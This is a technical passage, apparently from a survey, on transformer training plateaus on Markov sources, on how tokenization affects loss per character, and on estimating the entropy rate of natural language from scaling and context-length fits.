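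The argument also applies to predictors that skip tokens, such as one that uses only the token two places back. When rows are independent and uniformly distributed, no position in the context is more useful than another. A plateau near the order-1 loss therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the most recent token. It is worth altering the context tokens one at a time to see which one it uses.

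### Four algorithms on a finite pool of chains

If the training sequences come from a finite pool, a model can also stop at a solution that no order-j optimum describes. Gibson and colleagues distinguish four algorithms:

| | Evidence: token frequencies | Evidence: transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate probabilities from the sequence | 1-Gen | 2-Gen |
| Identify the chain and use its stored rows | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |

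1-Gen is the unigram strategy, and 2-Gen counts transitions. 1-Mem uses token frequencies only to infer which stored chain produced the sequence, then predicts from that chain's row for the current token. Its prediction therefore depends on the last token but not on the order of the earlier ones.

Gibson and colleagues calculated a Bayes predictor for each of the four algorithms and compared the network's predictions with them during training. Almost every network began with predictions close to those of 1-Gen. With a small pool (below about 94 chains), the network passed through 1-Mem on its way to 2-Mem. With an intermediate pool, it jumped to 2-Gen before drifting to 2-Mem. With a large pool (above about 7,000 chains), Gibson and colleagues expect it to stay at 2-Gen.

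The upper threshold is an extrapolation from how the delay before memorisation grew with the pool's size. A second estimate, from the share of chains the network memorised, gave about 5,000.

The lower threshold seems to depend on which mechanism forms first. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the chain's identity raised it about tenfold. With 94 chains, some of 64 otherwise identical runs switched to 2-Gen early and others had not switched after 50,000 iterations, so a single run near the threshold is weak evidence about what an architecture can learn.

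When the training pool is of intermediate size, a network that has paused at 2-Gen is near-optimal on new chains, but its loss on chains from the training pool is still about 0.18 nats above the optimum after 256 tokens.

Gibson and colleagues also explain how the unigram plateau ends. In a reduced model, the transition to 2-Gen depends on δ, the first layer's preference for the previous token, and β, the second layer's preference for matching tokens. An induction head needs both, so a rough calculation gives only a combined effect proportional to βδ and predicts a saddle point where both are zero. A more careful calculation adds two small effects that increase δ and β separately.

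The push on δ arises because a randomly drawn chain returns to the token it visited two steps earlier slightly more often than chance. When Gibson and colleagues removed this correlation by resampling the second-to-last token, δ grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, as their theory predicts. The push comes mainly from the part of the network that averages earlier tokens, a part the final solution doesn't use. So the unigram solution may both delay learning, as Edelman and colleagues found, and provide the signal that ends the delay.

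Both pushes weaken as sequences get longer. When the model trains on every position, the predicted length of the plateau grows roughly as $2n/(\ln n)^2$, so going from 128 to 1,024 tokens would make it about four times as long. This prediction held for plain stochastic gradient descent. Other optimisers and position encodings introduced effects that the theory doesn't capture.

### Do transformers fail on higher orders?

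Early studies reported that models failed to reach the optimum at order 2 and above. Makkuva and colleagues trained on interleaved copies of the 0.2 and 0.3 chain, for which $H_0$ and $H_1$ are both 0.673 nats and the order-2 optimum is 0.545. The loss stayed at 0.673, with tied or untied weights and at every depth they tried. It reached the optimum only when they restricted attention to a window of recent tokens. A one-layer model succeeded with windows of up to about 50 tokens, but with a window of 100 it predicted only the long-run frequencies. Deeper models needed even shorter windows.

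In *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, Rajaraman and colleagues report the same for the order-2 switching chain. Models with up to 8 layers and 16 heads stayed at the unigram loss until the researchers gave them multi-character tokens. Later experiments succeeded at much higher orders, but under different conditions:

| Work | Source | Architecture | Training iterations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
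| Makkuva and colleagues | fixed, interleaved, order 2 and above | standard, up to 6 layers | 8,000 | stays at $H_0$ unless the window is short |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, tokenization | fixed, switching, order 2 | standard, up to 8 layers | not listed with the other settings | stays at $H_0$ |
| Edelman and colleagues | fresh, order 2 | attention only | – | three heads succeed, one stops at order 1 |
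| Rajaraman and colleagues, constant depth | fresh, up to order 8 | standard, one head, 2 or 3 layers | up to 25,000 | close to the optimum |
| Varre and colleagues | fresh, order 2 | simplified, 2 layers, 2 heads | 16,384 | reaches order 2 after plateaus |

The clearest conflict is between the single-head results on fresh sources, and the constant-depth paper also presents it that way. The simpler architecture or the shorter training could explain the failures. The lower bound for attention-only models can't explain them, because with two layers and one head it applies only to sources of order 4 or higher, and Edelman and colleagues' single-head models already stopped at order 1 on order-2 sources.

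The later successes all used fresh sources, so the failures on fixed sources have to be considered separately. Limited expressive power is not a plausible cause of those failures. Predicting the interleaved source only requires a head to attend two places back, and a model with full attention can imitate any short window by giving older tokens almost no weight. For fresh sources, the construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can* means that a plateau in a two-layer, single-head model need not come from limited expressive power either.

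The problem is therefore more likely to be in training, which is consistent with the effect of the window. If attention starts out nearly even, the useful token gets 2% of the weight in a window of 50 tokens and 0.1% in one of 1,024, so the signal for learning to attend to it is correspondingly weak. Results from a different task also support this explanation, since plateaus there lengthen with sequence length.

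These sources may also be unusually hard to learn, because the most recent token alone doesn't help predict the next one. With random transition rows, each additional token of context normally lowers the best possible loss, so a model can improve in steps.

It is not known whether the fixed-source failure is permanent. The proof of a bad local minimum covers only order 1 with tied weights, but the order-2 models failed with untied weights too. A run of 8,000 iterations can't distinguish a permanent failure from a long plateau, especially with the cosine schedule that Makkuva and colleagues used, which shrinks the learning rate towards the end and flattens the curve even if the loss could still fall. A fairer test would train on the same source for several times as long with a constant learning rate. Another would train with a short window, then remove the restriction and continue training.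 If the loss then stays at 0.545 nats, the model can represent the optimal solution without the restriction, and the difficulty is only in reaching it through training.

### Matching symptoms to causes

Several causes can be present at once, and the first two often look identical until the model has trained for much longer. Checking the reference first takes the least compute because it requires no new training.

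| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is still falling slowly, or it flattens just as the learning rate shrinks | Too little training | Continue for several times as long with a constant learning rate, using several seeds |
| The loss matches a lower-order optimum, and altering older tokens leaves the predictions unchanged | A lower-order solution | Untie the weights, shorten the attention window, or start from weights that already use the full context |
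| Training and test losses level off together, and neither more data nor longer training helps | Limited expressive power | Add heads, layers or width, or put hand-constructed weights into the same architecture and measure their loss |
| The training loss is well below the test loss, or the model does well on the training pool and badly on new chains | Too little data | Add training sequences or chains and see whether the difference shrinks |
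| The gap is negative, or it disappears when the prior, the units or the scored positions change | A wrong reference | Score the true rows and the right Bayes predictor on the same tokens with the same code |

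## Comparing losses when the model reads multi-character tokens

In the experiments so far, each token was one symbol of the source. Practical language models use a tokenizer, which first groups the characters of a text into longer pieces. From here on, the source produces characters, and a token is a string of one or more characters that the model treats as one unit. The order k, the alphabet size S and the optima $H_j$ refer to characters.

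A tokenizer consists of a dictionary of tokens and a rule for encoding new text. The greedy rule takes the longest token that matches the start of the remaining text, then repeats. With the dictionary 0, 1, 01 and 10, for example, it encodes 0011010 as 0, 01, 10, 10. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common method in language models, builds its dictionary by repeatedly merging the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in the training text. It encodes new text by applying the same merges in the same order. Joining the tokens gives back the original string under both rules, so tokenization preserves all the information in the text, but it changes the loss per token.

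### Loss per character

The order-1 switching chain that changes character with probability 0.8 has an entropy rate of 0.500 nats. If we encode it greedily with the four-token dictionary above, a token's first character is followed by a different one with probability 0.8, so 80% of tokens are pairs and the average token length is 1.8 characters.

To predict the next token, a model has to predict its length and its first character. The length adds 0.500 nats to a perfect model's loss. After a pair, the first character adds another 0.500 nats. After a single 0, the first character adds nothing, because the encoder would have produced 01 if a 1 had come next. The total averages 0.901 nats per token.

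| Predictor | Loss per token | Characters per token | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unigram model over characters | 0.693 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Best unigram model over the four tokens | 1.194 | 1.8 | 0.663 |
| Perfect model over the four tokens | 0.901 | 1.8 | 0.500 |

Judged by loss per token, the perfect model looks worse than one that ignores context entirely. The conversion is

$$\text{loss per character}=\frac{\text{total loss on the test text}}{\text{number of characters}}=\frac{\text{loss per token}}{\text{average characters per token}}.$$

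The lowest possible loss per character is the source's entropy rate, whichever tokenizer is used. The lowest possible loss per token is that rate times the average token length, so it differs between tokenizers. Accuracy and perplexity per token have the same problem. Dividing a model's loss per token by the average token length gives its loss per character, provided both are measured on the same test text.

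Ordinary text shows the same effect. Situngkir, Lumbantobing and Surya (2025), in *Syllabic Agglutinative Tokenizations for Indonesian LLM*, fitted unigram models to Indonesian Wikipedia. When they enlarged a BPE dictionary from 680 to 1,166 tokens, the loss per token rose from 5.72 to 6.17, but tokens also grew from 2.38 to 2.73 characters, so the loss per character fell from 2.40 to 2.26. Single characters gave 2.88. (The paper labels these values as bits, but they are probably nats, since single characters of ordinary text usually have an entropy of around 4 bits.)

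### Several tokenizations of one string

The string 0011010 can be split into tokens from the four-token dictionary in ten ways, but the encoder produces only one of them, the canonical tokenization. A softmax gives some probability to all ten, so the probability that the model generates the string is their sum. Scoring only the canonical tokenization therefore overstates the loss for the whole string by −ln s nats, where s is the canonical tokenization's share of the string's total probability.

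The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the string, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) did this for two older models, GPT-2 and BLOOM, in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* On Wikipedia, GPT-2's loss fell from 1.1076 to 1.1026 bits per character when they included the other tokenizations, a difference of 0.45%. Most differences were below 0.5%, and the largest was 2.0%, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. Long and rare words contributed most to the differences. For 90% of the word-like pieces in the Wikipedia text, the canonical tokenization had a sampling probability above 0.999.

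Later work also found that most of the probability is on the canonical tokenization. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that the canonical probability was practically equal to the total for strings short enough to compute the total exactly. Sampled estimates for the remaining tokenizations are less reliable. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) compared a standard sampling estimate with a lower bound on the true value, which they got by summing the probabilities of many distinct non-canonical tokenizations. The standard estimate was below this bound more than half of the time for every combination of model and dataset, and 83% of the time in the worst cases. Published differences of this kind are therefore more likely to be too small than too large, although Chirkova and colleagues used a different sampling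 scheme, which was accurate on short sentences.

One can also forbid the other tokenizations instead of giving the model credit for them. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, prove that restricting a model to canonical token sequences and rescaling its probabilities lowers the loss by $-\log Z$ per string, where Z is the probability that the model generates a canonical sequence. For Llama 3.1 8B the reduction was 1.4 bits per string, which implies that about 38% of the sequences it generates are canonical. Across six models and two datasets, the loss fell by 0.3% to 1.0%.

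Computing Z requires sampling, but Vieira and colleagues also tested an approximation that takes little compute. It removes the impossible tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. They prove that this can't increase the loss on canonical text.

These percentages come from natural text and don't carry over to Markov sources, where the differences under study are often much smaller. Suppose a model of the switching chain is perfect except that after a single-character token it gives 1% of its probability to tokens that can't come next. Its canonical loss is 0.0011 nats per character too high, which is twice the excess of the good model in the earlier measurement example. Removing the impossible tokens eliminates this error. Whichever score the experimenter uses, its expected value can't be below the entropy rate, because the probabilities over strings never sum to more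 than 1.

### An order-2 source with a small dictionary

A tokenizer can also change how hard a source is to learn. For *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, Rajaraman and colleagues trained transformers on the order-2 switching chain. Without tokenization, the models stayed at the unigram loss of 0.693 nats, though it is disputed whether this plateau is permanent. The first version of the paper says only that the models fail, while the published version, *An Analysis of Tokenization* by Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran, says that they are incredibly slow or fail. With a BPE dictionary of ten tokens, models with up to 70 times fewer parameters approached the optimal loss of 0.500 nats per character.

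The trained models seemed to make little use of context. Rajaraman and colleagues used a 20-token dictionary to encode 2,000 characters as about 500 tokens, then plotted the model's next-token distribution at every position. The distribution was nearly the same throughout, so the model was again close to a unigram model, but over tokens instead of characters.

Transformers can learn the order-1 version of the chain without a tokenizer, and on it tokenization mainly made training faster. The smallest untokenized model to come within 10% of the optimum had 9,010 parameters and the smallest tokenized one had 17,880, but the tokenized model reached any given loss in less time. With the same number of layers, heads and embedding dimensions, the tokenized model converged sooner but ended at a slightly higher loss.

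### Why longer tokens help a unigram model

How can a model that ignores context come close to the optimum? Consider a simple tokenizer that cuts text from an order-1 chain into blocks of r characters, with every possible block in its dictionary. The best unigram model gives each block its long-run probability, so its loss per block is the entropy of r consecutive characters. The first character contributes $H_0$, because the model doesn't use the previous block, and each of the others contributes $H_1$. Dividing by r gives

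$$\frac{H_0+(r-1)H_1}{r}=H_1+\frac{H_0-H_1}{r}.$$

The unigram model is at a disadvantage only at the start of each block, so its extra loss per character shrinks as blocks get longer. For the order-1 switching chain with switching probability 0.8, blocks of r = 4 characters give a loss of 0.500 + 0.193/4 = 0.549 nats per character, with a dictionary of 16 tokens.

At order 2, the first two characters of each block lack full context, and the excess is $(H_0+H_1-2H_2)/r$. For the order-2 switching chain with blocks of four characters, this gives a loss of 0.597 nats. In the experiment, transformers using ten BPE tokens achieved a considerably lower loss. The learned tokens may suit the source better than arbitrary blocks, but the transformers probably also used some context that is hard to see in a plot.

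Blocks use a dictionary inefficiently, because their number grows as $S^r$ and many of them hardly ever occur. If the switching probability is 0.999, for instance, a few long alternating tokens would cover most of the text, but getting within a factor of two of the optimum with blocks would require r = 87, or about $10^{26}$ tokens.

### A guarantee for learned dictionaries

The main theorem of Rajaraman and colleagues shows that dictionaries learned from data need far fewer tokens. It assumes that every transition has a probability of at least δ. For any dictionary size d large enough that ε is below 1, there is then a tokenizer with at most d tokens for which the best unigram model satisfies

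$$\text{loss per character}\ \le\ \frac{\text{entropy rate}}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{0.99\,\ln d}.$$

With δ = 0.2 and d = 10,000, ε is 1.609/9.118 = 0.177 and the bound is 1.21 times the entropy rate, so the loss is at most about 21% above the optimum. For the bound to be within a factor of two of the optimum, d has to be about $1/\delta^2$. For δ = 0.001, that is a million tokens instead of $10^{26}$.

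The proof relies on long, improbable tokens. A unigram model can capture every dependence inside a token, because each token in the dictionary has its own probability. It only misses the influence of earlier text on the token's first character. Since every transition has a probability of at least δ, that influence can change the token's probability by a factor of at most 1/δ, which adds at most ln(1/δ) nats to the loss per token. If a typical token has probability P, the model's total loss on it is at least about ln(1/P). The avoidable share of the loss is therefore at most ln(1/δ) divided by the average of ln(1/P), which shrinks as tokens become less probable.

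The remaining step is to show that a practical method finds such tokens. The LZW tokenizer, based on the Lempel–Ziv–Welch compression algorithm, reads the training text from left to right. It adds the shortest string that isn't yet in the dictionary, then continues after that string. From 0100111 it learns 0, 1, 00 and 11. Trained on roughly d characters, it learns, with high probability, every string whose probability is above $1/d^{0.99}$. The greedy encoder extends each token as far as the dictionary allows, so the tokens it uses have probabilities of about $1/d^{0.99}$. This makes ln(1/P) about 0.99 ln d, the denominator of ε.

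The table compares the guarantee with the exact loss from simple blocks of 13 characters, which need 8,192 tokens. Both are for order-1 switching chains that switch with probability 1 − δ, and losses are in nats per character.

| δ | Entropy rate | Blocks of 13 characters | Guarantee for d = 10,000 | Conjectured guarantee for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.608 | 0.519 |
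| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.077 |
| 0.001 | 0.0079 | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.016 |

For δ = 0.2, the simple blocks are within 3% of the optimum, far better than the theorem guarantees for learned tokens. The proof allows for an extra ln 5, or 1.609 nats, at each token boundary, but the boundary between two blocks adds only 0.193 nats on this chain. The theorem becomes useful when δ is small and the source is highly predictable. The last column applies a conjecture from Rajaraman and colleagues that the logarithm of $H_0$ divided by the entropy rate could replace ln(1/δ) in the formula. This would also extend the result to sources with forbidden transitions, for which δ is zero and the present theorem gives no guarantee.

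The guarantee improves only with the logarithm of the dictionary size. Halving ε requires squaring d, so increasing the dictionary from 10,000 tokens to 100 million reduces the allowed excess over the entropy rate from 21% to 10% when δ = 0.2. Large alphabets weaken the guarantee further, because δ can't exceed 1/S. With 100 characters and 50,000 tokens, a common dictionary size, the bound is at least 75% above the entropy rate for every source. Because the bound is a ratio, it also allows a large additive gap when the entropy rate is high.

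Larger dictionaries also need more data, since the model has to learn a probability for every token. For LZW, Rajaraman and colleagues show that learning a unigram model to within 1% takes about $d^{1.01}/(\delta\times 0.01^2)$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dictionary size. That is around 550 million samples for d = 10,000 and δ = 0.2. So for a given amount of data there is a best dictionary size, beyond which the error from estimating token probabilities outweighs the gain from longer tokens.

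Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the same dictionary can be nearly optimal with one encoding rule and almost as bad as single characters with another. Even the four-token dictionary can increase the loss. If the source is a sequence of fair coin tosses, the best unigram model over characters is already optimal at 0.693 nats per character. Greedy encoding makes the tokens dependent, because a single 0 never precedes a token that starts with a 1, and this raises the best unigram loss over tokens to 0.924 nats per character.

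On ordinary text, unigram models over the dictionaries of five existing language models (31,000 to 51,000 tokens each) had losses of 1.45 to 1.84 per character. Models that predict each character from the previous one had losses of 2.38 to 2.49. Tokenization therefore reduced the loss more than one character of context did, although the token models had many more probabilities to fit.

### A training string on which BPE fails

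No comparable theorem exists for standard BPE. Each merge changes the frequencies of all the other pairs, which makes the later steps hard to analyse, and some training strings lead to a useless dictionary.

Rajaraman and colleagues construct one for an order-2 source in which each character equals the one two places back with probability 1 − δ, where δ is small. Sequences from this source consist of long stretches, either constant (0000… or 1111…) or alternating (0101…). The training string has only alternating stretches, repeating 01 for about 2/δ characters, then 10 for the same length, and so on. This string is about as probable as any single typical sequence from the source.

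BPE first merges 0 and 1 into 01, then merges two of these into 0101, and keeps doubling the token length until one token covers a whole stretch. It never creates a token for 0000 or 1111, because the training string doesn't contain them. New sequences from the source are constant about half of the time, and the encoder encodes those stretches one character at a time. As δ approaches zero, the entropy rate does too, but the loss of any unigram model over this dictionary stays above a fixed positive value.

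Such training strings are possible but presumably rare, and a theorem about BPE would have to prove that they are rare. Rajaraman and colleagues instead analyse a variant that splits about $d^2$ characters of training text into $d$ pieces and learns at most one token from each. Using fresh text for every merge makes the statistics manageable. This variant's loss is guaranteed to be at most roughly twice the optimum, the bound that was too lenient in the earlier discussion of thresholds.

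The bound is also useful only for extremely large dictionaries, because one of its error terms is proportional to $1/(\delta^9\ln d)$, and for δ = 0.2 the factor $1/\delta^9$ is about two million. Unless the unstated constant is tiny, no realistic dictionary would make that term small. In the experiments, models with ten BPE tokens did much better than this theory can explain. Whether the factor of two is necessary remains open.

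### What one or more tokens of context add

All of these guarantees concern models that ignore earlier tokens, which real transformers don't have to do. *Effective Context in Transformers* (Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten, 2026) extends the theory to predictors that see the last w tokens. If every window of w tokens covers at least j characters, the best such predictor has a loss per character of at most $H_j$, the order-j optimum. Once j reaches k, $H_j$ equals the entropy rate.

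The proof converts a character-level predictor into a token-level one. To get a token's probability, the new predictor multiplies the probabilities of its characters by the probability that the next character doesn't extend it into a longer token. It then divides by the probability that the previous token had ended, because that is already known from the encoding. Over a long text these end-of-token probabilities cancel almost completely, so the two predictors' total losses differ by at most a constant.

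For an order-1 source, one token of context is therefore enough with any greedy dictionary of this kind, because every token contains at least one character. The perfect model in the four-token example needs only the previous token to reach 0.500 nats. So the 21% in the earlier theorem allows for a model that ignores context, and is little guide to how a transformer that uses context will perform.

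Dictionary size matters more at higher orders. Combined with the LZW result, the analysis of Fesharaki and colleagues implies that with d = 10,000 and δ = 0.2, nearly all tokens cover at least 5.7 characters, so three tokens normally cover the context of an order-12 source. When a small share of windows is too short to cover the context, the bound rises by that share times ln d, divided by the average token length, so the shortest windows matter as well as the average length. On the WikiText-103 collection of Wikipedia articles, this penalty stayed close to zero for 128-token windows when the span to be covered was at most about three to five times 128 characters.

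The experiments tested the idea on a fixed two-character source of order 12, using four-layer transformers with about 790,000 parameters and BPE dictionaries of up to 20 tokens. Without tokenization, the model needed a window of 12 characters to reach the entropy rate. With larger dictionaries, it reached that rate with fewer tokens of context and in fewer training steps. The theory explains the shorter windows but not the faster training. The untokenized model's success also fits the earlier evidence that limiting the window makes fixed high-order sources learnable.

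### Splitting characters into smaller units

Some language models read bytes instead of tokens, so one character may take several bytes. Fesharaki and colleagues prove that splitting characters this way can raise the lowest loss that a model with a limited window can reach, even when the window is long enough to cover the whole context.

For example, suppose a source picks a or b by a fair coin toss, and an encoder writes a as 00 and b as 01. The entropy rate is 0.693 nats per character. If a predictor sees only the last two bits and they are 00, the next bit is equally likely to start a new character, in which case it is always 0, or to complete the current one, in which case it is a fair coin toss. The best prediction therefore gives 0 a probability of 0.75. This ambiguity raises the predictor's lowest possible loss to 0.909 nats per character, even though its window is as long as a whole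 character and earlier characters don't affect the next one.

In general, the extra loss comes partly from this uncertainty about position and partly from older characters that the window cuts off. The second part disappears when the window spans more than k characters. Fesharaki and colleagues confirmed the effect with transformers on an order-2 source with an alphabet of eight characters, each written as three bits. With a window of nine bits, the loss settled above that of a model that read three whole characters.

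A model doesn't have this problem if it knows where each character begins, for example because it always reads from the start of the sequence and can count positions. A longer window can also help. In the example above, a 1 occurs only as a character's second bit, so a single 1 anywhere in the window removes the uncertainty. For a model with a short window, the entropy rate is the wrong reference, because part of the measured gap may come from the encoding, and training can't remove that part.

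## Judging closeness to the optimum when the source is unknown

Nobody knows the transition probabilities or the order of natural text, so nobody can calculate its entropy rate. Researchers can measure only a model's loss, which is the sum of the entropy rate and the excess loss. A loss of 0.6 bits per character shows that the entropy rate is at most 0.6 bits per character, but the model might be nearly optimal, or a better one might halve the loss.

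Without assumptions about the source, a sample of text can only give an upper bound on the entropy rate. Suppose a program expands a secret 256-bit key into a long string of bits that looks like fair coin tosses. No practical predictor does better than 0.693 nats per bit, but the key determines every bit, so the entropy rate is zero.

Even the upper bound can fail if the model memorised parts of the test text during training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, reduce this risk by testing models on web pages from an August 2026 crawl, but they warn that such pages may still quote older text.

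### How much a limited context can cost

The order-j optima $H_j$ exist for any stationary source, even one with unlimited memory, and they approach the entropy rate $H_\infty$. How far $H_j$ can be above $H_\infty$ depends on E, the mutual information between the past and the future. Knowing everything before some point saves a total of E nats in predicting everything after it.

To see the connection, suppose two ideal predictors start at the same point in a text. One has read everything before that point and the other has read nothing, but both see each new token as it arrives. After i new tokens, the expected loss of the predictor without the past is $H_i$, and that of the other is $H_\infty$. Adding up the differences gives

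$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\,(H_i - H_\infty).$$

None of these terms is negative, and they never increase. Each of the first j + 1 terms is therefore at least $H_j - H_\infty$, so

$$(j+1)(H_j-H_\infty)\le E,\qquad\text{or}\qquad H_j-H_\infty\le\frac{E}{j+1}.$$

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved this with j in place of j + 1, for sources that need not be stationary. Their intuition is that when a short-context predictor does badly, the token it failed to predict carries information about the earlier tokens outside its context. That information totals at most E nats, so the predictor can't keep doing badly for long.

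On the order-2 switching chain, $H_0$ and $H_1$ are both 0.193 nats above the entropy rate and every later $H_j$ equals it, so the gaps sum to E = 0.385 nats. For j = 1 the bound is 0.385/2 = 0.193 nats, which equals the true gap.

For a hidden Markov source, E is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states, however slowly the source mixes. With 1,000 states that is 6.9 nats, so the best predictor with 690 tokens of context is within 0.01 nats of the entropy rate. But Sharan and colleagues show that, under a complexity assumption, any efficient algorithm for learning this predictor needs a number of observations exponential in the context length for some hidden Markov sources.

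### If the past carries unlimited information

If E is infinite, the bound is infinite for every j, so it doesn't limit the gap. The order-j optimum still approaches the entropy rate, but with no guaranteed speed. For example, E is infinite if the gap shrinks in proportion to $j^{-0.3}$, and halving the gap then takes about ten times as much context.

Some researchers think language is like this. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, trace the idea to Wolfgang Hilberg, who argued in 1990 from Shannon's guessing experiments that the total entropy of a text grows only as the square root of its length. The entropy rate would then be zero. Łukasz Dębowski later restated the hypothesis in terms of the information that neighbouring passages share, which can grow without limit whether or not the entropy rate is zero.

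Lufkin and colleagues tested this version on 500 books and 500 long scientific documents. They used four language models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to score each passage twice, with and without the equally long passage before it. The difference between the two scores grew roughly as a power of the passage length over three orders of magnitude, with exponents between 0.56 and 0.66 and no sign of a plateau. Doubling the length of both passages therefore increased the information they shared by about half.

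This is good evidence that distant text helps, but it doesn't show that E is infinite. The documents were at most about 131,000 tokens long, and growth could stop beyond that. The saving is also a difference between two model losses and need not equal or bound the true mutual information.

The form of the growth is uncertain too. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, studied repeated passages in novels and found that a power of the logarithm of the length often fitted at least as well as a power of the length. Her measurements use Rényi entropies, which give frequent passages more weight than ordinary entropy does. If ordinary entropy behaves the same way, E is infinite under either form. Whether the entropy rate of language is above zero remains open.

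### Extrapolating the loss to longer contexts

One common way to estimate the entropy rate is to measure a model's loss at many context lengths, fit a curve such as

$$L(j)=F+A\,j^{-b},$$

and take the constant F, the floor, as the estimate.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured such curves for four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context. It was also still falling on Wikipedia but seemed to level off on poetry. They did not fit a limiting value to the curves, and they note that the limit for C4 might be zero.

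A longer context could lower the loss just by helping the model identify the topic and style more precisely, without any direct link between distant words. The loss would then level off once the model had identified them. Scheibner and colleagues saw no plateau, so they conclude that if this explanation is right, the remaining entropy must be below half a bit per character.

In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, De Giuli (2026) digitized these curves by hand from the published plots and fitted floors to them. His theory treats each document as the product of a random grammar. The first use of each grammar rule in a text provides some information, and new rules become rarer as the text goes on, so the loss falls towards a floor roughly as a power of the context length.

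The fitted floors on C4 were 0.84 bits per character for Qwen3, 0.76 for Llama 3.2, and 0.71 and 0.72 for the other two models. For OLMo 2, one of those two, the floor was 0.69 on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry. The fits are close over most of the range, but for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 the measured loss keeps falling where the theoretical curve flattens, so their fitted floors are probably too high.

The assumed speed of the decline matters a lot. In De Giuli's fits, the excess shrinks with an exponent b between 0.64 and 0.91. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) report much smaller exponents, 0.325 for the children's stories of TinyStories and 0.265 for the Wikipedia articles of WikiText. They trained small transformers on increasing amounts of text and fitted the decline at short contexts, where the losses had nearly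 converged.

These exponents also depend on the assumed floor. Cagnetta and colleagues rescale their curves by treating the whole loss as proportional to a power of the context length, which amounts to assuming a floor of zero over the range they study. Fitting the same losses with a positive floor would give a larger exponent, so a small exponent fitted in their way is not independent evidence for a low floor.

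### Fitting a floor to model and data size

The other common estimate comes from scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and training sets grow. A typical law is

$$L(N,D)=F+A\,N^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta},$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Researchers call F the irreducible loss, because neither a larger model nor more data would remove it.

Even if this law is exactly right, F is not necessarily the entropy rate. The models in the fit see at most j tokens, and the excess loss splits into

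$$L-H_\infty=(L-H_j)+(H_j-H_\infty).$$

Larger models and more data can reduce only the first difference, so the floor can't be lower than $H_j$. If we instead extrapolate one model's loss to longer contexts, the floor includes whatever error that model would still make with an unlimited context.

The two kinds of extrapolation are also related. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that a model can learn to use tokens at a given distance only once their correlation with the next token exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt D$. More data therefore makes longer contexts useful. From this they predict that the loss falls with data as a power law, whose exponent is the exponent of the loss's decline with context length divided by twice the exponent of the correlations' decay with distance. The prediction matched their transformers' losses well, but it gives only the rate of decline, not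 the floor.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated floors for two kinds of text. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, they extrapolated from the losses of publicly released models given 512 bytes of context and got a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model they measured under these conditions, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, which is 0.045 bits per byte, or 7.5%, above that floor. The estimate is for predictors that see 512 bytes, and the entropy rate may be well below it.

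A shared floor for the August 2026 web pages was fitted to 28 sets of models from five families, assuming that each family's loss above the floor is the sum of two power laws in model size. One power law describes the loss that disappears when the predictions of several similar models are pooled, which could be measured directly, and the other describes the rest. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte, and floors from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted almost as well.

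DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached 0.334 nats, so the floor cannot be higher than that if the test pages were new to the models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore cut this range off at 0.334 nats. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is 5% above the best-fitting floor and 28% above the lowest floor in the range.

One of their main findings also depends on the floor. The share of the excess loss that pooling removes grows with model size when the floor is 0.317, but with a floor of zero it shrinks in all four families of public models for which they made the comparison.

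### Comparing estimates

These figures use different units, texts and contexts. Almost every character in plain English text takes one byte, so bits per character and bits per byte are nearly the same. Converting from tokens introduces more uncertainty. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) estimated 2.56 nats per token for Reddit stories, using the slope of Llama 3.3 70B's total loss against story length. They give a typical token length of 3 to 4 characters, so their estimate is equivalent to 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character.

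| Text | Longest context | Bits per character or byte | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit fiction | about 2,500 tokens | 0.92–1.23 | measured loss |
| Poetry | 2,048 tokens | 1.20 | floor fitted to context length |
| Wikipedia | 4,096 tokens | 0.69 | floor fitted to context length |
| C4 | 2,048 or 4,096 tokens | 0.71–0.84 | floors fitted to context length, four models |
| C4 | 1,024 tokens | 0.60 | lowest measured loss |
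| FineWeb-Edu | 512 bytes | 0.64 | lowest measured loss |
| FineWeb-Edu | 512 bytes | 0.59 | floor fitted to released models' losses |
| Web pages, August 2026 | 1,024 tokens | 0.48 | lowest measured loss |
| Web pages, August 2026 | 1,024 tokens | 0.46 (0.38–0.48) | floor fitted to model size |

Zhong and colleagues call their value an entropy rate estimate, and it is close to the figure of about 1 bit per character that they cite from Shannon. But it is one model's loss on short texts, so it is an upper bound on the entropy rate of this kind of fiction. The comparison with Shannon is also inexact because his alphabet had only 27 symbols, without capitals or punctuation.

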